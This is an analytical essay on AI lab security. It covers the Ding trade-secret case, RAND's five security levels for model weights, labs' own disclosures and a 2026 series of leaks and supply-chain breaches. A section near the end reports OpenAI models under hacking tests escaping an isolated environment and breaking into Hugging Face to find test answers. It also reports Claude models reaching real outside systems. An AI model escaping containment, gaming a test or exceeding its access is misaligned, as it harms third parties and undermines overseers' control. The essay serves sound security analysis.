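On 19 October the US government also imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four Chinese entities tied to MiraclePlus, which had given seed money in exchange for a share of Ding's company. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) lists an investment manager and several investment partnerships among those sanctioned. China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" and promised unspecified measures in response.

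The sanctions add little to the evidence from the trial. The State Department said that Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft of trade secrets, wording that also covers a company that took part but gained nothing. Officials made that decision without having to persuade a jury. All five targets are companies or investment vehicles, and the published reasons concern their links to Ding's business, not orders from Beijing.

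### Did anyone use the documents?

Ding's lawyers maintained that he never used, sold or passed on the documents, and they disputed that the documents were trade secrets. In her opening statement, defense lawyer Lora Krsulich accused prosecutors and Google of turning the company's rules for employees into criminal law. She told the jury, "You can be a bad employee. That is not a crime," according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026).

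The jury rejected her argument about trade secrets, and Chhabria let the theft verdict stand. The claim that Ding never used the documents is harder to dismiss, though it could not clear him of theft, because copying a trade secret with the required intent is enough. The indictment describes his activities in detail but mentions no occasion when he gave the files to Rongshu, his own staff or a Chinese official. The FBI found them in his own account.

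Zhisuan also had little time to build anything with the material. Ding was still looking for investors in late November 2023, and the FBI seized his devices six weeks later. If he had the only stolen copies, investigators may have recovered all of the material, although The Next Web wrote that it is "still gone".

Ding could have used the stolen files to advise Rongshu without sharing them. The company wanted to develop software that speeds up machine learning on GPUs, which was close to his work at Google, and he was connected with it during the uploads. Advice informed by Google's designs could have been valuable. But there is no public evidence that he gave such advice, or that a Chinese company improved its systems as a result. The case therefore doesn't support prediction 5, that theft would help rivals catch up.

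### Rivals at home and buyers abroad

Other AI developers have accused departing employees of theft, sometimes for the benefit of an American competitor. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in a federal court in California. It alleged that he had copied confidential files about its chatbot, Grok, before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The following month xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to obtain xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the first version of the complaint against OpenAI because it did not describe misconduct by OpenAI itself, but she allowed xAI to file a revised version.

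A complaint gives only the plaintiff's account, and companies have other reasons to sue a competitor that is hiring their engineers. If xAI's allegations against Li are true, they support the prediction about insiders. But most of the warnings came from a fear that a foreign government or a careless developer would get hold of a leading lab's technology, and the allegations are relevant to that fear only if OpenAI counts as careless.

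Theft is also hard to separate from ordinary hiring. Californian law lets engineers move to a competitor almost at will, and they take their knowledge with them. A rival may get much of the benefit of stolen documents by hiring the person who wrote them. This supports a LessWrong commenter's 2022 argument that espionage accounts for a small share of how research spreads.

Cases with a foreign destination are more worrying but less related to AI. In February 2026, federal prosecutors accused three Silicon Valley engineers of taking trade secrets from Google and other technology companies and moving some of the files to Iran. The charges centre on processor security and, as far as the public record shows, are unproven. The same month, the United States sanctioned Operation Zero, a Russian company, for brokering secrets stolen from an American company, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions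 Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). That theft did not involve an AI lab either, but it shows that an insider may be able to use a broker to find a foreign buyer.

### How the prediction about insiders fares

Ding is a clear example of the kind of disloyal insider DasSarma had warned about. He had legitimate access, a financial motive and a plan to leave, and he lied to his employer's investigator. The background checks that Ladish and Heim recommended would probably not have stopped him, because he had worked at Google for three years before he copied anything, and Rongshu offered him a job after the copying began.

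The evidence that staff were deceived is weaker. The colleague who scanned Ding's badge knew that Ding was travelling and that the scans would mislead Google, but may not have known what the favour was for. In the 2024 phishing campaign, attackers tried and failed to deceive OpenAI's employees.

The share of serious breaches that involve insiders is hard to estimate. Court cases probably overstate it, because employees are easier to identify and arrest than hackers overseas. On the other hand, a company that catches an employee early can dismiss them quietly, so some insider cases may never become public. The evidence so far consists of one proven theft, a handful of allegations and a contractor's role in the unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026. It partly supports prediction 3, since disloyalty has caused demonstrable damage but deception has not yet caused as much.

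Ding's case is weak evidence about whether an insider could steal model weights. The 14,000 pages he took probably come to a few gigabytes at most, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's weights. Copying a whole model through a work laptop would take far longer and be much easier to spot. Many more people also need access to design documents, or to a staff forum like OpenAI's, than to weights. A lab could therefore protect its documents as poorly as Google did in 2022 and still guard its weights well.

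## Where labs stand on RAND's five security levels

The hacker who got into OpenAI's forum and the engineer who copied Google's files were both weak attackers compared with the governments that most worried the people warning about lab security. Their success shows that two labs had gaps, but a lab could close those gaps and still be unable to stop an intelligence service. RAND's scale of five security levels reflects this difference by ranking protection by the strongest attacker it should stop. Google DeepMind and several independent analysts now use RAND's terms.

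### How RAND built the scale

RAND published a short interim report in 2023 and the full version, *Securing AI Model Weights*, in May 2024. The full version draws on interviews with 32 experts (RAND 2024). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, including eight in security. Most of the others came from national security agencies and the security industry.

In the first of four steps, RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the skill and resources behind an operation, from amateurs up to the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most. It then listed 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights, including software flaws, stolen passwords, compromised suppliers, bribery and physical break-ins. Nearly all had worked against real targets. RAND included the rest because most of the experts who commented thought they were likely to emerge, or because several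 said states had used them in secret.

Next, the experts scored how feasible each attack method was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming that the victim was an average technology company with basic security. If a class of attacker scored above 1 for a method, RAND required the matching security level to include a defence against that method.

Eight of the 38 methods are probably out of reach for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for states. A company that has only dealt with criminals may have no defence against these methods.

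The scores are careful but rough judgments by well-placed people. RAND described them as a "center of mass" of opinion. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and they agreed much less about states than about amateurs and criminals. RAND was also not fully independent of the people who had warned early on that the labs were insecure. It thanked Heim and Karnofsky for helping with editing, reviewing and strategic thinking, and its experts included Jason Clinton, who led Anthropic's security team.

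### What each level should stop

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of the defences it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Software updates, a second login factor, access only for people who need it |
| SL2 | Most professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights only on guarded servers, logs of sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Very few people with access, approval by more than one person, software that makes copying weights hard, two independent layers of security |
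| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption of weights even while in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

Whether a company needs SL4 or SL5 security against a given intelligence service depends on how much the service wants what the company has. RAND estimated that the top states can run SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year, but they reserve their greatest efforts for a few targets. Ladish said in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that SL4 might be enough for a company ranked 400th on China's list of targets, but he expected the leading AI companies to be near the top.

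RAND's SL3 covers both criminal gangs and disloyal employees because defending against them takes a similar investment, but the measures only partly overlap. A lab can therefore be close to SL3 against gangs and well short of it against its own staff.

Strength in one area also doesn't make up for weakness in another. A lab with excellent defences against hacking is still insecure if someone can bribe an engineer to copy the weights, or if a forgotten copy is stored on a poorly protected machine. RAND did not intend the lists as a formal standard, and a lab could reach the same protection by other means.

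### How long SL5 might take

SL1 and SL2 are within reach of any competent company, since they consist mostly of existing products and good industry practice. SL3 requires a company to reduce the number of people and programs that can access the weights. SL4 reduces productivity much more than SL3, and some of the technology it requires was immature when RAND was writing. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a chip works on it. In mid-2024, RAND thought this was feasible in the near term but not yet ready for commercial use.

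RAND wrote that achieving SL5 "is currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. It had excluded measures that needed new scientific research from SL5, so the remaining obstacles were mostly engineering and cost. The hardest part is protecting the copies of the model that serve customers. RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, so those copies need specialised hardware that still has to be developed.

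RAND's full report says some of these efforts may take years. Ladish, who had read the interim version and talked to some of the people behind it, said RAND's work suggested that some of the research and development could take as long as five years, but that he didn't know enough to judge whether that was right. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), an attempt to turn the top level into 43 specific controls, aims for protection against states by 2028 or 2029, four or five years after RAND's report, though this is a target rather than a forecast. The standard starts with buildings, hardware and staff because they take the longest to change.

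RAND's experts disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every kind of attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's best operation. The second view resembles that of the pessimistic LessWrong commenter in 2022. If it is right, prediction 6, that adequate protection would take years and extraordinary effort, is too optimistic. Public evidence can't settle the disagreement, because states are best at hiding the operations that would test these opinions.

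### Ideas are harder to guard than weights

The OpenAI hacker and Ding both took knowledge of how a lab builds and runs its models, but neither took weights. RAND deliberately left such knowledge out of its 2024 scale. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND report, extends the method to cover it. The report identifies 44 ways to obtain this knowledge and defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, using the same five classes of attacker.

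They also put a figure on the value of the knowledge, finding that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is about the yearly gain Aschenbrenner estimated.

Insights are harder to contain than weights because they can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Even a loyal employee can give away a secret at a conference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts, who rated methods that exploit people as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers.

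The main defence is compartmentalisation, with each person and system holding only part of the knowledge. This slows research, because researchers make progress partly by hearing what their colleagues are doing. At ISL4 and ISL5, a lab might have to restrict researchers' travel, vet staff to government standards and have them work in shielded rooms. A lab could reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its insights.

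This supports the LessWrong commenter's pessimism more for ideas than for weights. It also suggests that prediction 5, that theft would help rivals catch up, depends more on stolen ideas than its wording implies, because ideas are easier to steal than weights and are useful for every later model.

### Who has graded the labs

RAND has never published a grade for a named lab. It said that judging whether a real system meets a given level is "challenging and even controversial", and reported only that many organisations had already adopted many of the measures, especially at the lower levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures for the lower insight levels.

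The published ratings are outsiders' estimates. In February 2024 Ladish's "informed guess" was that most labs were between SL2 and SL3, though he thought they might differ quite a bit. He thought they could stop most opportunistic attackers but could not fully stop well-resourced criminals, or stop even moderately resourced attacks by states. He had left Anthropic in 2022, and he later noted that his comments about the company reflected an outsider's understanding.

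*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, but it doesn't explain the grade or distinguish between companies. It also describes Anthropic's security failures that year as evidence of a low baseline. That is hard to reconcile with SL3, since a company at that level should have every SL2 measure in place, including monitoring for configuration mistakes.

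The later estimate is half a level higher than the one from two years earlier, but the two can't establish a trend because they come from different people and neither rests on an audit. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that labs' levels are "not publicly stated anywhere". The speaker also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. SL2 rules that out, so any lab that allows it would fall below SL2 on that point. The speaker named no lab and expected the practice to decline.

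### What the companies disclose

Anthropic has published the most detail. In its February 2026 risk report, it described the protection for its stronger models, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The 3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale, not RAND's SL3. ASL-3 aims to protect weights against most non-state attackers, including criminals and companies engaged in espionage.

The report lists ten notable controls. A second employee has to approve requests for access to the weights. Staff log in with physical security keys, and their computers run only approved software. The network also limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. A thief could copy the two-terabyte model described earlier in about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but would need six months at one megabit per second. Anthropic hasn't published its actual limit. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits.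 Some called them extremely useful, while others said that they don't work and would badly hamper legitimate use.

According to the report, the protection does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with similar means, or "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic wrote that defending against such people "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

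The definition of a sophisticated insider is based on access rather than skill. It covers anyone who has persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access, so an ordinary engineer with the right permissions would count. Outsiders can't tell how many people qualify, or to what extent the definition covers staff at the cloud companies that run the machines. The exclusion also matters for defending against outside attackers because, as RAND pointed out, a hacker who takes over an employee's account can do much of what the employee can do.

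OpenAI has said less about which attackers its measures should stop. Its Preparedness Framework sets safeguards for two grades of dangerous capability, High and Critical. The 2025 version described a security standard for High models in general terms, without naming the attackers it covered, and left the Critical standard for later. It requires additional security controls while OpenAI is developing a Critical model, even if the company never releases it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* credits OpenAI with being unusual in accepting this principle, but finds the details vague or missing.

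That gap became more important in 2026. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking. It had therefore scaled up tests of its security controls so that they would be "appropriate for a deployment of these capabilities". Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra became OpenAI's first model to reach that level. OpenAI may well have strengthened its protection a great deal, but outsiders cannot place it on RAND's scale because it has not stated which class of attacker it protects against.

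Google DeepMind is the only one of the three to have used RAND's levels directly. In 2025 its Frontier Safety Framework recommended levels from SL2 to SL4 for different AI abilities. It reserved SL4 for AI that could do AI research largely without human involvement, and recommended SL3 for systems slightly short of that. These recommendations were for the whole industry, and DeepMind said its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. They also don't show which level DeepMind has reached.

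All of these accounts come from the companies themselves, which can be wrong about their own safeguards. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's second risk report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, which the company had not noticed earlier. That gap concerned misuse rather than theft, but a gap in security could also go unnoticed.

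### One lab's gap

Anthropic has disclosed enough about its security to compare its protection with what its models might need. It says it aims to protect against most of the attackers covered by SL3, but not sophisticated insiders or a few very strong criminal groups. It also has some measures that RAND lists only at SL4, such as allowing computers to run only approved software. Its limit on outgoing data only partly meets another SL4 measure, because RAND calls for hardware to enforce the limit and Anthropic enforces it in the network. Anthropic's description of its security therefore fits about SL3, but confirming that would take an inspection.

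How much protection the company needs depends on the yardstick.

| Yardstick | Level needed | Stated protection | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own policy, February 2026 | ASL-3 | ASL-3 | None |
| RAND's scale, if states make standard attempts | SL4 | About SL3, minus some insiders | At least one level |
| RAND's scale, if a top state makes theft a priority | SL5 | About SL3, minus some insiders | At least two levels |

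The gap in the first row is zero partly because Anthropic lowered the requirement. On 14 May 2025, it changed its policy so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It reported putting ASL-3 into effect the same month.

There is still a reasonable case for that requirement. ASL-3 is for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The people who most need such help are individuals and small groups, who can't attack a lab the way a state can, so security that keeps out most attackers would prevent most of that danger. The case gets weaker as models become good at hacking and research, because even a government that already has weapons scientists would have reason to steal those abilities.

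RAND did not specify what level a given model needs, so its scale doesn't show which of the other two rows is right. One way to decide is to use Google DeepMind's recommendation of SL4 once AI can do AI research largely without people. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. By DeepMind's standard, Anthropic might therefore need SL4 within months.

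Anthropic's main security goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements across the company by 1 July 2027. This would harden its systems considerably but would not guarantee protection against states. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by the time research automation arrives, but if both dates in the roadmap hold, automation could arrive up to half a year before the main security goal is met. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), roadmap goals are public aims that the company can revise, not hard commitments.

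### AI attackers and the level a lab needs

RAND's scores described what attackers could do in 2024, and RAND warned that the feasibility of some methods might change substantially. AI has since changed what weak attackers can do.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network built by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The network was small and weakly defended. The institute reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model covered by Anthropic's February report.

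The AI Security Institute's next test was much harder. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it built a network called Zero Energy, reviewed the design for security and planted no way in, so the models had to find one themselves. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped its last run, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute put the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

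Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer". Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience.

Stealing from an AI lab would be harder than this $168 test. The institute had switched off the safeguards that make the public version refuse such work, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A lab has staff watching for intruders, and a thief who gets in still has to move terabytes out unnoticed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found limits to the model's ability to discover new flaws in real software and hardware. The model solved 39 per cent of the hard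 challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category.

RAND's SL3 means protection against criminals and insiders, whatever tools they have. If criminals can cheaply rent or steal a tool that finds new flaws in a well-designed network, stopping them requires some of the defences that RAND reserved for stopping states. A lab that met SL3 in 2024 and changed nothing could therefore have fallen below it by 2026, even with every item on RAND's SL3 list still in place.

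RAND's lower levels, for example, call for "frequent" or "very frequent" software updates. That used to be enough because attackers needed time to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that this time has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. Even a company that updates every week would then be exposed for days.

AI helps attackers much less with bribing an engineer or getting into a building, and those methods are part of what separates the top levels from the rest. Defenders can also use AI to find their own flaws first, and a lab has access to its best model before any thief does. That advantage may not last long. In 2025, open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards, were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier on hacking tests. The AI Security Institute has since measured a smaller gap, though it cautioned that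 its finding did not predict whether open models would match the most recent jumps. A lab therefore has perhaps a few months to prepare for attackers using something like its current model, or no time if someone steals the weights.

### Weak defences and slow repair

Later evidence bears out prediction 1, that lab defences were too weak for capable attackers. Anthropic's statement is better evidence for this than either outsider's grade, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness. The statement covers only one lab, but RAND's view that standard products can't protect an online system from a determined state applies to every company that sells access to its models. No lab has publicly claimed otherwise. Labs are better defended against ordinary criminals, whom the prediction did not cover.

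The labs have also made progress. Anthropic's security team grew from two part-timers in 2022 to a few dozen people by February 2024, and planned to double again soon. Its leader, Clinton, had long experience at Google. Two years later, the company described a layered security system with controls that few ordinary businesses have.

Anthropic's work on stronger protection has been slower. In May 2026 it postponed the first phase of two ambitious security projects from May to September to concentrate on more immediate improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks, on which SL5 depends, were feasible within the next one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". In October it reported that it had built prototypes of its main systems under extreme security, mostly to measure how much that security would reduce productivity. It had not focused on equally strong physical security,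 but it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. This work is far from meeting SL5, but it is the kind of early work that RAND and the *SL5 Standard* call for.

Lost productivity helps explain the pace. Ladish guessed that SL5 might take about a third of an AI company's budget, and a lab that spent so much would fall behind competitors that didn't. He thought commercial incentives could get labs to SL3, and some to SL4, but not to SL5. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* after studying seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and health care. Regulators and industry bodies had set up those regimes because they believed market forces were not enough. Of four approaches for AI, Mitch and colleagues rated self-regulation lowest for the security it would achieve, and thought government-enforced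 standards had the best chance of stopping state attackers but would burden the industry most.

Prediction 6 is partly borne out. Nearly four years after Ladish and Heim's warning, the lab with the most detailed public record still put state attackers out of scope, so the prediction that protection would take years looks right. It is harder to say whether protection takes extraordinary effort, because no lab is known to have made an effort as large as Ladish had in mind. Anthropic tried seriously and improved its security a good deal after 2022, but it put some of its most ambitious security work behind other priorities. A lab that spent a third of its budget on security might reach SL5 sooner than RAND's work suggested, or the extra money might save little time because new data centres and specialised chips take years to build.

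## The 2026 security failures at Anthropic, OpenAI and their suppliers

Between March and July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and firms they worked with had a series of security failures. Most involved far less skill than the state operations Ladish and Heim had stressed, and several began outside the labs. These failures are the best test so far of prediction 4, that attackers would also target suppliers and partners.

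### Anthropic's two leaks in March

On 26 March, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had left descriptions of an unreleased model in a data store that anyone could search. In a draft blog post, Anthropic called the model Claude Mythos and said it believed the model posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. The store held nearly 3,000 documents and required no login, according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Suffers Two Data Exposures in Five Days*. Anthropic blamed a configuration error in the system that manages its web content, and closed the store after reporters contacted the company.

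Five days later, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding tool (Nolan, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, 2026). The Deep Dive put the leak at 512,000 lines and called it Anthropic's second such packaging failure in 13 months. Anthropic told Bloomberg that the release had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials (Ghaffary and Anderson, *Anthropic accidentally exposes system behind Claude Code*).

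Neither leak involved an attack on Anthropic, so they don't show how well it resists attackers. They also did limited damage. Claude Code runs on a customer's computer and passes work to the model, so its source code could help a competitor build a similar tool but doesn't contain the model. The draft post revealed Mythos twelve days before its launch. The repeated packaging failure is more worrying than either leak, because it suggests that Anthropic did not fully fix its release process after the first one.

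### The breach at Mercor

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data for AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Such a company can learn a good deal about its customers' unreleased models, because a lab's data requests show what it is trying to improve.

The attack on Mercor started with LiteLLM, a free code library that connects applications to AI services. In March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in it to collect login credentials from computers that installed it. The malicious code was online for only hours, but developers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day. Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026).

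Lapsus$, the group that had stolen data from Nvidia in 2022, then claimed to have Mercor's data. Nolan reported that the group claimed up to four terabytes, including source code and database records, while The Record reported hundreds of gigabytes. Both figures come from Lapsus$, which makes money from extortion and so has a reason to exaggerate. It is unclear how Lapsus$ got the data, although researchers at the security firm Wiz believed TeamPCP had begun working with the group.

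Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic started investigations. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) suggested that the hackers might have obtained the methods labs use to train their models, but Nolan wrote that reports of leaked customer datasets and projects were unconfirmed. If the hackers got those methods, a rival could learn a lab's algorithmic insights without breaching the lab itself. There is no public evidence that any rival has done so, so the breach doesn't support prediction 5, that theft would help rivals catch up.

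### How outsiders reached Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic did not put it on general sale. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave access to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their own systems first.

A handful of people in a private online forum got access to Mythos the same day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported this on 21 April, citing documents and an anonymous source. The forum was a channel on the chat service Discord whose members collect information about unreleased AI models. They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

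The group that gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos model used the login of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group guessed the model's address using material about Anthropic's past practices from the Mercor breach, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026). They may have had no contact with the Mercor hackers, since The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* describes the material as publicly available by then.

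No one seems to have planned this chain of events. TeamPCP was collecting credentials from thousands of companies, Lapsus$ wanted money, and the Discord group was curious about new models. A lab that checks each supplier separately could easily miss a route that combines one supplier's leaked data with another's login.

Anthropic said it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through an outside vendor's systems. It had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. It does not appear to have published findings since. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, which the company has not confirmed.

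The contractor's employee counts as an insider if they knowingly let the group use their access. The Next Web wrote that the employee appeared to have helped at least in part. That would be a second case of disloyalty supporting prediction 3, that insiders would be one of the main ways attackers get in, but the claim comes from an unnamed source and the employee worked for a supplier.

The group was apparently still using Mythos when Bloomberg published, two weeks after gaining access. Anthropic's wording suggests that it learned of the access from reporters, though it may have had earlier suspicions. The group would have been hard to spot because it had valid credentials and reportedly avoided hacking tasks so as not to attract attention.

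### Using a model without holding its weights

The Mythos case doesn't support prediction 7, that weights would be stolen, because as far as anyone knows the Discord group never had the model's weights. When people use a model through a service, they send text to the developer's machines, which run the model and return an answer, so the weights stay on those machines. The developer can also record what users ask, filter dangerous requests and cut off anyone it catches, none of which it can do with a stolen copy.

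Temporary access to a model like Mythos could still do lasting harm, though. In testing, it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. A criminal with two weeks of access might have collected a list of such flaws and kept using it after Anthropic closed the account, until the flaws were fixed. By all accounts the group didn't do this, but that was its own choice, and Anthropic had restricted the model so that it wouldn't have to rely on strangers' good intentions.

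David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if "some random Discord online forum" could get in, China already had. This was a guess, so it isn't evidence for any of the predictions. He argued more convincingly that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access to Mythos. Anthropic had a good reason to share the model, since defenders can't prepare with a tool they don't have, but every organisation it added meant more logins that someone could misuse.

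### Poisoned code at OpenAI

OpenAI's security problems that spring came from free code libraries, as Mercor's had. The first library was Axios (unrelated to the news outlet), which programmers download more than 100 million times a week. Attackers took over the account of one of its lead maintainers and published two malicious packages, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*.

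On 31 March an automated process at OpenAI downloaded and ran the malicious code. The process had access to the certificate that Macs use to verify that an application, such as ChatGPT, comes from OpenAI. A thief could have used the certificate to pass off malware as OpenAI's software. In *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), OpenAI concluded from the timing that the attackers probably had not obtained the certificate, but replaced it anyway. OpenAI traced the problem to its own settings, which let the process download new versions of the library automatically, with no waiting period in which someone might notice that a version was malicious.

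In May, TeamPCP distributed 84 malicious packages connected with TanStack, another set of free programming tools, according to Paganini's *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages* (2026). The malware infected two OpenAI employees' computers and stole what the company called "limited credential material" from internal source code repositories. After the similar Axios attack about six weeks earlier, OpenAI had started to introduce settings that would have blocked the download, but these two computers didn't have them yet, as it explained in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026).

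The Axios attack gives very little support to prediction 2, that states would increasingly target labs. Security experts attributed the attack to North Korean hackers, but Google considers the group financially motivated, according to Çıtak (2026), and OpenAI was one of many organisations that used the library. State-linked hackers did get malicious code running inside a leading lab, but there is no sign that they were targeting it.

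### When the intruder is the lab's own model

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual refusals reduced. The models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to escape a test environment that was meant to be isolated. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers, according to OpenAI (2026). Hugging Face caught the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials but said the company had found no tampering with the public models it hosts. OpenAI disclosed its models' role five days later. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging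 Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI said its security team had discovered the unusual activity. But the company apparently did not know that the models had entered another company's systems until Hugging Face's announcement, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged earlier warning signs in its August technical report, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. The models also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from its security monitoring tool.

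OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. This happened in six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. All six took place in the test environment of Irregular, a supplier that Anthropic relied on to keep its models contained.

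Early writers on lab security barely foresaw this. DasSarma came closest when she briefly raised the risk of letting a new model run code with network access. Ladish and Heim wrote about criminals, spies and deceived employees. AI systems that act against their makers' wishes are a central worry of AI safety, but these writers mostly treated that problem as separate from keeping attackers out.

Some of Ladish and Heim's reasoning about human attackers also applies to models. OpenAI's models got out through a flaw in another company's software, much like the route they expected human attackers to use. Their advice on people applies less well, because background checks are no use on models and the threat of prison doesn't deter them. A model under test also starts inside the lab's network, and the lab has to let it try to hack things to find out whether it can.

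This makes the July incident an imperfect test of prediction 1, that lab defences were too weak for capable attackers, because an outside hacker would have had to get in first. It is closer to a test of what a very skilled insider could do, and such an insider could evidently gain extensive access. However, Axios lists credentials but not model weights among the things the models reached inside OpenAI.

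### The companies' assurances

Anthropic and OpenAI responded similarly to the spring's incidents. Anthropic said it had no indication that the Mythos access had affected its own systems. After both library attacks, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or compromised its intellectual property.

These assurances are probably true. OpenAI hired outside investigators both times and admitted embarrassing details, such as the faulty settings. It was also far more open than after the 2023 breach, which it did not announce. If the contractor's login gave access only to the vendor's environment, then the barrier between the vendor and Anthropic worked.

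But a finding of "no evidence" is only as reliable as the company's ability to find evidence, and OpenAI's record that summer was mixed. By late June its staff had seen models reaching the internet without permission and had received an alert, but still hadn't recognised how serious the problem was. Anthropic gave its assurance while its investigation was still under way. The assurance also omits that people were using Mythos outside the limits Anthropic had promised to place on access, which was a failure whether or not they had touched a core system.

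### Suppliers as a way in

Prediction 4 is borne out, since attackers reached lab data or secrets through suppliers several times in about two months. The TanStack case has the strongest evidence because OpenAI confirmed the theft of credentials. The Mythos case depends more on press reports, but the group demonstrated its access to a reporter, and Anthropic's statement pointed to a vendor. Information about Anthropic's habits from the Mercor breach apparently helped the group find the model.

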